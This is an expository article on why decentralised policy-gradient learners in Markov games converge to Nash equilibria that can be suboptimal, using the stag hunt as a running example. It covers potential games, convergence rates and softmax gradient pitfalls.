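# Suboptimal equilibria reached by decentralised policy-gradient learners in Markov games: causes, detection and remedies

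## Markov games and agents that each follow their own reward gradient

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The agents may be opponents in a board game or units on the same side of a computer battle. A simple way to train them is to let each agent improve its own behaviour from its own reward, without coordinating the changes. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, credit this approach with much of the recent success of learning in games. They also show it failing in a two-player, two-action game, where the players usually settle on an outcome that gives both of them less reward than they could have got.

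An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Some games have several equilibria, and one may give every player a lower reward than another. Learners that each follow only their own reward can converge to the worse one. They can also fail to converge at all, which is a different problem with different remedies.

### The game

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists know as the stochastic game and trace to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. In the form that Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, use, it consists of:

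- a finite set of states $S$ and a set of $n$ agents;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set of actions $A_i$ (one action from every agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the joint action $a$;
- a reward function $r_i(s, a)$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states.

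At each step of a Markov game, all agents observe the state and act simultaneously, so none can react to the others' current actions. In that state, their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. With one agent, a Markov game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning.

An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability with which it takes each action in each state. Its value under the whole set of policies $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward:

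$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. We can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the game ends after any given step. Each agent $i$ has its own value $J_i$, which depends on every agent's policy. The agents' rewards may be identical (a team), exactly opposed (a zero-sum game), or anything in between.

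The smallest interesting case has one state and one step. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, two hunters are tracking a stag when a hare appears. Each must decide at once whether to stay with the stag or take the hare. Tang and colleagues give these example payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Stag** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
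| **Agent plays Hare** | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

Two hunters who both hunt the stag earn 4 each, and two who both hunt the hare earn 1 each. If one hunts the stag and the other the hare, the stag hunter gets −10 and the hare hunter gets 3. Payoffs vary by author. In Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a hare hunter always gets 3 and a lone stag hunter still gets 1, so a hunter loses far less by wrongly trusting the other to hunt the stag.

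### One agent's gradient step

Agents have a decentralised policy when each draws its action independently of the others, given the state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

This restricts the joint behaviour the agents can produce. Suppose both hunters play Stag half the time. If they draw separately, all four cells of the table are equally likely and each hunter averages −0.5. A single controller could toss one coin for the pair and send both after the stag or both after the hare, earning them 2.5 each on average, but no pair of separate policies can produce this distribution over joint actions.

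In decentralised policy gradient, every agent nudges its own policy in the direction that raises its own value, and all agents do so at the same time. Zhang, Ren and Li (2022), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, write the update as

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i + \eta\, \nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and Proj moves the result back to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The gradient covers agent $i$'s own policy only. When the policy is simply a table of probabilities, each entry of the gradient has a readable form:

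$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \pi_i(a_i \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d_\pi(s)\; \bar{Q}_i(s, a_i)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in state $s$, and $\bar{Q}_i(s, a_i)$ is agent $i$'s expected return after taking $a_i$ there, averaged over the other agents' current policies. So an agent learns slowly in rarely visited states, and it learns only the average return of each action under the other agents' current policies.

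Real agents do not know these quantities, so they estimate them from play. In Leonardos and colleagues' method, each agent plays an episode, adds up its own reward, and uses the total to weight the change in probability of the actions it took. A little random exploration keeps the variance of the estimate bounded. They call the method independent because each agent needs only its own rewards, actions and view of the environment.

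### Fixed partners and learning partners

Suppose every agent except one stops learning. The remaining agent then has an ordinary single-agent problem. Zhang and colleagues call it the agent's "averaged" Markov decision process, and its rewards and transitions are those of the game, weighted by what the others do:

$$\bar{r}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

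$$\bar{P}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The subscript $-i$ means "all agents but $i$". Suppose a door opens only when two robots push together. If the second robot pushes 30% of the time, the first robot faces a door that opens on 30% of its pushes, and it can learn about that door with any single-agent method. This reduction is exact. Garrido-Merchán states that the optimal policy of the resulting single-agent process is a best response, meaning a policy that earns the agent the most reward while all other policies stay fixed.

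An agent can treat the others as part of a stationary environment only while their policies stay fixed. If the second robot is also learning and comes to push 90% of the time, the door responds differently to the first robot's actions, and the first robot's earlier experience becomes misleading. In the stag hunt, when a partner plays Stag half the time, Stag is worth −3 on average and Hare is worth 2. When the partner plays Stag 95% of the time, Stag is worth 3.3 and Hare 2.9, so the best response switches from Hare to Stag even though the state and the available actions are the same. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. The convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer apply under it.

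It is less clear how much the other agents' changing policies hurt learning in practice. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained independent agents on a set of small StarCraft II battles against the built-in opponent. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that clips each update: once the probability of an action has moved about 20% from its old value, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Without clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps used for that comparison, and lowering the learning rate did not restore performance. The researchers suggest that clipping suppresses sudden policy changes that would disrupt the other agents' learning. This is plausible, but the experiment measured win rates, not how much the policies changed.

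### Equilibria, checked by hand

A set of policies $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium when every agent's policy is a best response to the rest:

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

A joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium when no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Trained policies are rarely exact equilibria, so this approximate definition is the one that matters in practice. The Nash gap, which is the largest gain any agent could get from such a change, can be used to test them.

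In the stag hunt the check takes four comparisons:

- Both play Stag, for 4 each. Whoever switches to Hare gets 3 and loses 1, so this is an equilibrium.
- Both play Hare, for 1 each. Whoever switches to Stag gets −10 and loses 11. This is an equilibrium too.
- One plays Stag and the other Hare. The stag hunter can go from −10 to 1 by switching, and the hare hunter from 3 to 4. This is not an equilibrium, and it counts as an approximate one only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 11.
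- The mirror image fails in the same way.

Both equilibria are strict, since a player who departs alone always loses. The loss is also eleven times larger at the worse one. (The game has another equilibrium in which both players randomise.)

### From one controller to separate learners

A single controller maximising both hunters' total payoff can compare the 1 each receives at Hare–Hare with the 4 each would receive at Stag–Stag, and switch both together. A decentralised learner at Hare–Hare compares its payoff of 1 with the −10 it would receive by switching alone. Neither agent's gradient includes the gain from switching together, because each gradient holds the other agent's policy fixed. Decentralised training loses this comparison as well as the shared coin.

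Decentralised policies scale better with the number of agents than a central controller does. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that $N$ agents with 10 actions each have $10^N$ joint actions. With ten agents, a controller must choose among ten billion joint actions in every state, while separate policies need only ten probabilities per agent. A controller also needs a communication channel to every agent while they act, which many applications lack.

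Most current methods fall in between. They are actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a second network that estimates returns. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the actors will never have. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use the names that are now standard: MAPPO for PPO with a critic that takes global information, and IPPO (independent PPO) for the version in which actor and critic both take only local input.

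| Training scheme | Who picks the actions | What the critic takes in | What the agents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actor-critic | One policy over joint actions | All agents' observations and actions | Everything |
| MAPPO | Each agent separately | Global information | The critic, often the actor's weights too |
| IPPO, shared weights | Each agent separately | One agent's observations | Network weights |
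| IPPO, separate networks | Each agent separately | One agent's observations | Nothing |

The label "independent" covers two rows of this table, which causes some confusion. The agents of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues share network weights, so *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) classes their method as centralised training. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes the shared version by calling it IPPO-PS. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), every agent has its own policy, critic and reward, which corresponds to the bottom row and is the closest match to the gradient update above.

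Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared critic does not restore what the controller had, at least for teams with a common reward and critics that have learned their values accurately. A critic that takes in every agent's history and action gives each separate actor the same expected gradient as a purely local critic. The stag hunt illustrates this, although its players have separate rewards. A critic that takes both actions as input learns all four payoffs, including the 4 for Stag–Stag. But the agent can adjust only its own action, so over many samples the partner's choices average out. Against a partner who plays Stag half the time, its average payoff is −3 for Stag and 2 for Hare, as before. In theory the shared critic also makes the gradient noisier. If it takes in the true state but not the agents' histories,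 it can also bias the gradient when agents see only part of that state.

Critics in real training are never fully accurate, so the choice between IPPO and MAPPO can still affect how easily the agents learn, and benchmarks favour each method in different cases. Yu and colleagues found the two nearly level on most StarCraft maps, with an occasional large gap. On a map of 27 units against 30, MAPPO won 93.8% of games and IPPO won 69.5%. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had earlier reported win rates of 80% for IPPO and 0% for MAPPO on a map called corridor. Yu and colleagues later got both methods above 98% there, which suggests that tuning and implementation explain a good part of such gaps. Newer results are also mixed. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, IPPO does better than MAPPO on three scenarios. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), on a task of redistribution across a network of centres, MAPPO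 cuts the final penalty from 17.81 to 5.68. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the gradient's average direction, not how well a network estimates it.

### Three ways for training to disappoint

Sometimes the policies never converge. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. One player can always gain by switching, so players with deterministic policies cycle through the four combinations forever. Gradient learners can also cycle, and Zhang and colleagues note that gradient play may fail to converge even in games with a single state. Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat reward curve in such a game is evidence of a cycle, not of convergence.

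Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. One cause is the factor $d_\pi(s)$ in the gradient, which is zero in states that play never reaches. For example, an agent may choose between going left, which ends the game with a reward of 0, and going right, which leads to a second state where one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. If its policy is to always go left, and to pick the −1 action in the second state, then the gradient in the second state is zero because play never reaches it. In the first state, going right is worth less than going left under this policy. The policy therefore doesn't change, although going right and then choosing the better action would earn the agent more. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that play reaches every state with positive probability. They also cite a result that in one-shot games with continuous actions,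 gradient learning can have resting points that are not equilibria even without unvisited states.

Hare–Hare is a third case, in which the policies are stable, each is a best response to the other, and more gradient steps change nothing. The hunters earn a quarter of what they would at the other equilibrium. Strictly speaking, only this case is a suboptimal equilibrium. A low payoff alone does not make an equilibrium suboptimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, two players who defect get 1 each and would get 3 each by cooperating, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, so the learners have no better equilibrium to reach.

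## Why learning stops at Nash equilibria, and why these need not be optimal

At Hare–Hare neither hunter can gain by switching alone, and gradient learning stays there. Zhang, Ren and Li prove more generally that if each agent stores its policy as a table of probabilities and play reaches every state, the points where decentralised policy gradient can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria. Their proof adapts an argument from single-agent reinforcement learning, where it shows that learning can stop only at an optimal policy. With several agents, it shows only that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone.

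### Why a resting point is an equilibrium

Decentralised policy gradient rests at a set of policies $\pi$ when no agent can shift its own policy in an uphill direction:

$$(\pi_i' - \pi_i)^\top \nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'$$

Such a point is a first-order stationary point, although the gradient there need not be zero. At Hare–Hare, each hunter's gradient is −10 for Stag and 1 for Hare, so any shift towards Stag lowers that hunter's expected payoff. The probability of Hare is already 1, so it cannot increase.

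Every Nash equilibrium is stationary, because if no change of policy helps an agent, no tiny change does either. The converse is less obvious, since stationarity concerns only tiny changes, while at an equilibrium large changes must not help either. Although an agent's value is not a concave function of its policy, Zhang, Ren and Li show in three steps that it has no poor local optima when the other agents' policies are fixed.

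The first is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford introduced for single-agent learning. Define the advantage $A_i(s,a)$ as agent $i$'s expected return after the joint action $a$ in state $s$, minus its expected return from $s$ under the current policies. Let $\bar A_i(s,a_i)$ be this advantage averaged over the other agents' current policies. If agent $i$ alone changes from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, then

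$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_{a_i} \pi_i'(a_i \mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a_i)$$

This follows from switching to the new policies one time step at a time. Each switch gains the average advantage of the new action in the state the new policies have reached by then. The total gain from a large policy change is therefore a sum of one-step gains, with advantages taken from the old policies and states weighted by the visit frequencies $d_{\pi'}$ of the new ones.

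The second step bounds that sum. In each state, the new policy does best by always taking the action with the highest averaged advantage. This advantage is never negative, because the averaged advantages sum to zero when weighted by the current policy. We can therefore replace the new visit frequencies with the old ones if we multiply the bound by the largest ratio $d_{\pi'}(s)/d_\pi(s)$ over all states.

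In the third step, what remains turns out to be the steepest uphill slope available to agent $i$. Its gradient entry for an action is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} d_\pi(s)\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, and $\bar Q_i$ differs from $\bar A_i$ only by a constant in each state, which cancels when probability moves from one action to another. The result is a property called gradient domination:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) \;\le\; \Big\|\frac{d_{\pi'}}{d_\pi}\Big\|_\infty \; \max_{\bar\pi_i}\,(\bar\pi_i - \pi_i)^\top \nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi)$$

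At a stationary point, the maximum on the right is zero. The assumption that play reaches every state keeps the ratio in front finite, so the left side cannot be positive for any $\pi_i'$. No agent can therefore gain by changing only its own policy, even by a large amount. In the stag hunt, which has a single state, the ratio is 1.

The result extends beyond rewards that add up over time. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) studies agents whose objective is a function of how often they visit each state and take each action, such as imitating an expert, exploring widely, or spreading a team over an area. These objectives have no ordinary value function, so the advantages above are not directly available. The paper still proves gradient domination for each agent, provided the objectives are differentiable and concave in the visit frequencies and the starting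 distribution gives every state some probability. Equilibria and stationary points then coincide again. This also gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists. The gradient step followed by projection is a continuous map from the set of policies to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and every fixed point is an equilibrium.

### Where the guarantee of a global optimum is lost

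With one agent, there are no other policies to hold fixed, so the left side of the inequality covers every possible policy and a stationary point is a global optimum. With two or more agents, it covers only the joint policies that can be reached by changing one agent's policy.

The argument does not extend to all agents changing their policies at once. The performance difference lemma still holds in that case, with joint advantages in place of averaged ones, but the third step fails because the gradient contains only averaged advantages. At Hare–Hare, the joint advantage of Stag–Stag is 4 − 1 = 3 for each hunter, while the averaged advantage of Stag is −10 − 1 = −11.

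The reason is visible if both hunters move a little way towards Stag together. Suppose each plays Stag with probability $\delta$, independently of the other. Each then earns on average

$$4\delta^2 - 10\,\delta(1-\delta) + 3\,\delta(1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 = 1 - 9\delta + 12\delta^2$$

When each learner moves probability $\delta$ from Hare to Stag, the gain from meeting at the stag is in the $\delta^2$ term, because both must independently draw Stag. The loss from missing each other is in the $\delta$ term, which dominates when $\delta$ is small. Their payoff falls from 1 to about −0.69 at $\delta = 0.375$ and does not return to 1 until $\delta = 0.75$. A single controller that moved probability $\delta$ directly from Hare–Hare to Stag–Stag would earn $1 + 3\delta$, which increases with $\delta$.

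A Nash equilibrium need not be optimal even when the agents share a reward. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, point out that a team with identical rewards can have many equilibria of different values, so a Nash gap of zero does not imply that the team is at its optimum. Garrido-Merchán says that treating a common-reward game as one decision process over joint actions is correct for a central planner but "silently false for independent learners", because it does not determine which of several optimal joint actions each agent will play its part in.

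### Games in which all gradients climb one function

The equivalence describes where learning can rest. It does not show that learning ever gets there, and in matching pennies it does not. Convergence proofs need more structure, and the best-studied kind is the Markov potential game. In such a game there is a single function $\Phi$ of all the policies such that, whenever one agent changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does:

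$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

It follows that $\nabla_{\pi_i} J_i = \nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi$ for every agent, so when each agent takes a gradient step on its own value, the agents together take one gradient step on $\Phi$. This still holds with projection because, as Leonardos and colleagues show, projecting each agent's policy separately gives the same result as projecting them all jointly. The agents therefore ascend $\Phi$ without exchanging any information, and they cannot cycle if their steps are small enough.

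A game with a common reward is a Markov potential game whose potential is the common value itself. The stag hunt is one too, although its rewards differ. If we set the potential at Hare–Hare to 0, the payoffs fix the other three cells:

| Potential | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Stag** | −10 | −11 |
| **Agent plays Hare** | −11 | 0 |

When one hunter switches alone, the potential falls by exactly what that hunter loses, which is 11 at Hare–Hare and 1 at Stag–Stag. The potential is therefore highest at Hare–Hare, so even a method that always found the global maximum of $\Phi$ would reach the equilibrium that is worse for both hunters. Because the potential reflects what agents gain by changing alone, it can rank equilibria differently from the payoffs the agents receive. Its highest point is guaranteed to be the team's best result only when the agents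 share a common reward.

A Markov game can fail to have a potential even when each of its states is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states and two agents. Agent A receives 2 in the first state and agent B receives 2 in the second, whatever they do. Actions don't affect rewards within a state, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the game changes state when the two agents choose different actions and stays in the same state when their actions match. The agents are in effect playing matching pennies to determine the next state, and the game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this cannot be a Markov potential game. Conversely, some Markov potential games contain a purely competitive state.

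Zhang, Ren and Li give a similar example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose state records whether both players cooperated last time. The players change policies one at a time until both are back where they started, and the gains of the players who made the changes add up to more than zero. A potential function would have to change by the same amounts and still return to its starting value, so this game has none.

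A Markov game has a potential if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect the transitions. It can also have one when each agent has its own local state, which only its own actions affect. Zhang, Ren and Li give the example of wireless devices that share a channel and drain their own batteries as they transmit. For games that only nearly have a potential, researchers now use the Markov α-potential game, in which the change in the shared function matches each agent's gain up to an error α.

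### How fast the agents get there

The proof that learners converge in a Markov potential game is short once gradient domination is in hand. With a small enough step size, each update raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the step. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the steps cannot all be long. A short step means that the policies are nearly stationary, and gradient domination turns "nearly stationary" into "nearly an equilibrium". Leonardos and colleagues obtain an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium this way within

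$$T = \frac{16\, n\, \gamma\, D^2\, |S|\, A_{\max}\, \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2}$$

iterations when the agents know their exact gradients. Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, $\Phi_{\max}$ is the bound on the potential, and $D$ measures how far the states that play visits can differ from those it starts in. When agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the order rises from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$.

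The bound is far from what happens in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that choose among four locations in each of two states, with $\gamma = 0.99$. For a game of that size, with $D$ and $\Phi_{\max}$ set to 1, the formula gives about $10^{15}$ iterations to reach a gap of 0.1. In the experiment, the agents took steps several thousand times longer than the theory allows and still learned the expected equilibrium in every run. When the steps were ten times longer still, the agents did not converge reliably. The formula is mainly useful for showing how the number of iterations scales.

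Zhang, Ren and Li compare their iteration bound for decentralised learners, also of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, with the one for a central controller. The decentralised bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, while the controller's grows with their product. However, the decentralised learners reach only an equilibrium, not the global optimum that the controller reaches.

Later work has mostly studied natural policy gradient, which rescales each agent's gradient to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. In a one-shot game with softmax policies (probabilities computed from exponentials of free parameters), the update multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta\,\bar r_i(a_i))$ and renormalises, where $\bar r_i$ is the action's average reward against the others' current policies. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential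 Games* (2021) proves that with a small fixed step size the policies converge to an equilibrium in the limit, but gives no rate. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) proves a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations for a variant in which agents approximate best responses. Sun, Liu and colleagues reduce this to order $1/\varepsilon$, the same as for single-agent learning, in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023).

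Their rate also depends on $\delta$, the smallest difference in average return between an agent's best and second-best actions, and on $c$, the lowest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions during training. Both can be very small.

| Update, with exact gradients | Order of iterations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient on probabilities | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Leonardos and colleagues; Zhang, Ren and Li |
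| Softmax gradient | $1/(c^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Zhang, Mei and colleagues |
| Softmax natural gradient | $1/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$ | Zhang, Mei and colleagues |
| Softmax natural gradient, after a finite number of steps | $1/(c\,\delta\,\varepsilon)$ | Sun and colleagues |

Learning from samples remains much slower, though part of the $1/\varepsilon^6$ seems to come from the method of proof. For games in their wider class that have a potential, Barakat and colleagues need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples from ordinary play, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the agents can query a simulator. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, treats a harder and more realistic case in which the game never restarts, and each agent sees one cost sample per time step and updates its policy only in the state it is currently in. The average Nash gap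 over $T$ steps then falls as $T^{-2/15}$, up to logarithmic factors and some fixed error terms. Halving the $T^{-2/15}$ part of the bound takes about 180 times as many steps.

All these rates measure the distance to some equilibrium, but they don't determine which one. Leonardos and colleagues note that gradient domination guarantees convergence only to a stationary point of $\Phi$, not necessarily to its maximum. Zhang, Ren and Li write that the equilibrium reached "is uncertain" and depends on the starting policies and on the shape of $\Phi$ around the equilibria. The Nash gap is zero at both Hare–Hare and Stag–Stag, so a faster algorithm may only take the hunters to Hare–Hare sooner.

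### Strict equilibria hold learners, and fully mixed ones do not

Some equilibria cannot be stable endpoints of learning. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that in a Markov potential game whose potential $\Phi$ is not constant, a policy is a strict equilibrium exactly when it is a strict local maximum of $\Phi$. They also prove that any fully mixed equilibrium, in which every agent gives every action positive probability in every state, is a saddle point of $\Phi$.

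At a strict equilibrium, every agent plays one action in each state, and every other action has a negative averaged advantage. Any small change of policies moves probability onto actions with negative advantage, so to first order $\Phi$ falls in every direction, including those in which several agents move at once. The gains from joint moves are second-order, so near the equilibrium they are too small to offset this fall. Hare–Hare and Stag–Stag are therefore both local maxima, with slopes of −11 and −1 respectively for a hunter who drifts away. Once the policies are close enough to a strict equilibrium, gradient learning reaches it in a finite number of steps.

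The stag hunt also shows why the mixed equilibrium behaves differently. If the hunters play Stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the potential is

$$\Phi(p,q) = 12pq - 11p - 11q$$

The slope of $\Phi$ in $p$ is $12q - 11$, which is zero at $q = 11/12$, and the same holds with the roles reversed. At $p = q = 11/12$ each hunter is indifferent between its two actions, and neither can change $\Phi$ alone. If the two deviate by $x$ and $y$, $\Phi$ changes by $12xy$, so it rises when both probabilities move in the same direction and falls when they move in opposite directions. The general proof uses the smallest group of agents whose joint change affects $\Phi$, and shows that some change by that group raises it. Since single agents are indifferent at a fully mixed equilibrium, the group has at least two members.

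These results do not cover equilibria in which agents randomise in only some states. They also do not show that almost every starting point leads to a strict equilibrium, which Leonardos and colleagues list as an open problem for Markov potential games.

In an experiment by Zhang, Ren and Li, two agents each choose between two networks, and a little noise sometimes puts an agent in the one it did not choose. They share a reward of 2 when both are in the first network, 1 when both are in the second, and 0 when they are apart. Both agents observe where each of them currently is, so the game has four states. Even this small game has 13 strict equilibria, with different total rewards. From random starting policies, the total reward rose at every iteration and levelled off at a value that depended on the start. The Nash gap went to zero each time.

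### How far below the optimum an equilibrium can be

Nothing in the definition of an equilibrium limits how bad it can be. Take a one-step game in which two agents share the same reward:

| Shared reward | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays A** | $K$ | 0 |
| **First agent plays B** | 0 | 1 |

For any $K > 1$, the best joint action is A–A, but B–B is also a strict equilibrium because an agent that deviates alone reduces the reward from 1 to 0. At B–B the team earns $1/K$ of the optimal reward, which is 1% when $K = 100$. As $K$ grows, this share approaches zero while the Nash gap stays at exactly zero. Dividing every reward by $K$, to fit the range from 0 to 1 that many of the theorems assume, does not change the share. A bound on how much the agents lose therefore requires an assumption beyond the existence of a potential, or even of a common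 reward.

The example shows how bad an equilibrium can be, but not how often learners reach it. Either agent does better by playing A once the other plays it with probability above $1/(K+1)$. With $K = 100$ that is about 1%, so learners end at B–B only if they start with almost no chance of playing A. Bad equilibria matter most when learners also reach them from many starting points, as they do with Hare–Hare.

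### When learners stop short of an equilibrium

The proof that resting points are equilibria assumes that play reaches every state, that the policy is a table of probabilities, and that each agent controls its own table. Real training often breaks these assumptions, and when one fails, learners can rest at a point where some agent could still gain by changing only its own policy.

An agent can have a tiny gradient and a large Nash gap, because the gradient in a state shrinks when agents visit that state less often. The bound by Zhang, Ren and Li grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient $M$, the largest ratio between how often any two sets of policies visit the same state. If the starting distribution covers all states, $M$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\min_s \rho(s))$. For a thousand equally likely starting states and $\gamma = 0.99$, this upper limit is 100,000, and its square is ten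 billion. If the game always begins in the same position, as most games do, the limit is infinite. Etesami's bounds avoid the mismatch coefficient, but they contain a term for how strongly one agent's action can alter the transitions, and that term does not shrink with more training.

Softmax policies create a different problem. Most neural policies use them, because they need no projection, but they add a factor to the gradient:

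$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \theta_{s,a_i}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d_\pi(s)\, \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \bar A_i(s,a_i)$$

An action that the agent almost never takes gets almost no gradient, however good it is. Suppose one hunter plays Stag with probability 0.999 while its partner always plays Hare. The hunter averages about −9.99 and could get 1 by switching to Hare, so the Nash gap is about 11. Yet its gradient for Hare is only 0.001 × 10.99, or about 0.011. In the limit, every deterministic policy has zero gradient, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Zhang, Mei and colleagues show that gradient domination holds only with an extra factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is here computed for the current policies. As $c$ goes to zero, the bound becomes vacuous.

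Natural policy gradient helps because it removes the agent's own small probabilities from its update. With the partner fixed at Hare, each update multiplies the hunter's odds of playing Hare by $e^{11\eta}$, so the hunter escapes quickly. Sun and colleagues explain that agents can still learn slowly, because an agent's own rescaling cannot cancel the other agents' small probabilities, which also enter its averaged advantages. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found in numerical tests that natural gradient learners could still get stuck. They propose a log-barrier, a small bonus on the logarithm of every action's probability that keeps all of them away from zero. It removes $c$ from the rate and restores order $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a somewhat worse dependence on the number of actions. Unlike their other softmax rates, this one does not require the assumption that stationary points are isolated.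 It still guarantees only convergence to an equilibrium, which may be suboptimal.

Neural networks and shared weights can break the third step of the proof, where the agent picks the best action separately in each state. A network uses the same weights for every state, so a change that helps in one state may do harm in another. Sharing weights between agents links their policies in the same way. Suppose a team earns one point if its first agent goes left and another if its second agent goes right, and both agents use a single shared policy that goes left with probability $p$. The expected reward is $p + (1-p) = 1$ for every $p$, so the gradient is zero everywhere. With $p = 1$, the second agent could double the team's reward by going right, but the shared policy cannot change the second agent's behaviour without changing the first's. Giving the network each agent's index as an input can avoid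 this particular problem.

Finally, the theory assumes that agents see the whole state. When they do not, the best policy may depend on everything an agent has observed and done so far, and a table over all such histories is far too large to learn. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) recovers a guarantee for the special case where each agent has its own hidden state, which only its own actions affect, and agents affect one another only through their rewards. The paper also assumes filter stability, meaning that each new observation brings two different beliefs about the hidden state closer together by a constant factor. Old observations then soon matter little, so a policy can rely on the last few steps.

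The game over these short histories is close to a potential game, and its approximate equilibria are also approximate equilibria of the original game. Agents can learn one without communicating. The resources they need grow faster than any polynomial in the required accuracy, but not exponentially with the number of agents. In simulations of a shared transmission channel and a cooperative grid world, the approximation improved as agents remembered more steps. The prospects are poorer when states are not decoupled, because agents that see different things can form inconsistent beliefs about the same situation.

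## Which equilibrium is reached: starting points and the risk of cooperating alone

Convergence proofs for Markov potential games guarantee that learners approach some equilibrium. In the stag hunt, if the gradients are exact and the steps small, the hunters' starting policies determine which one. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning converges to it. If training starts at a random point, the size of a basin is the probability of ending at its equilibrium.

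In the stag hunt, Stag–Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it pays both hunters more than Hare–Hare does. Hare–Hare is risk-dominant because Hare is the safer choice for a hunter who does not know what its partner will do. In a symmetric two-player, two-action game, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more against a partner who picks either action with equal probability, which here is Hare. Garrido-Merchán uses an equivalent test by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which squares the loss a player suffers by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger squared loss is risk-dominant, and the values are 1 for Stag–Stag and 121 for Hare–Hare.

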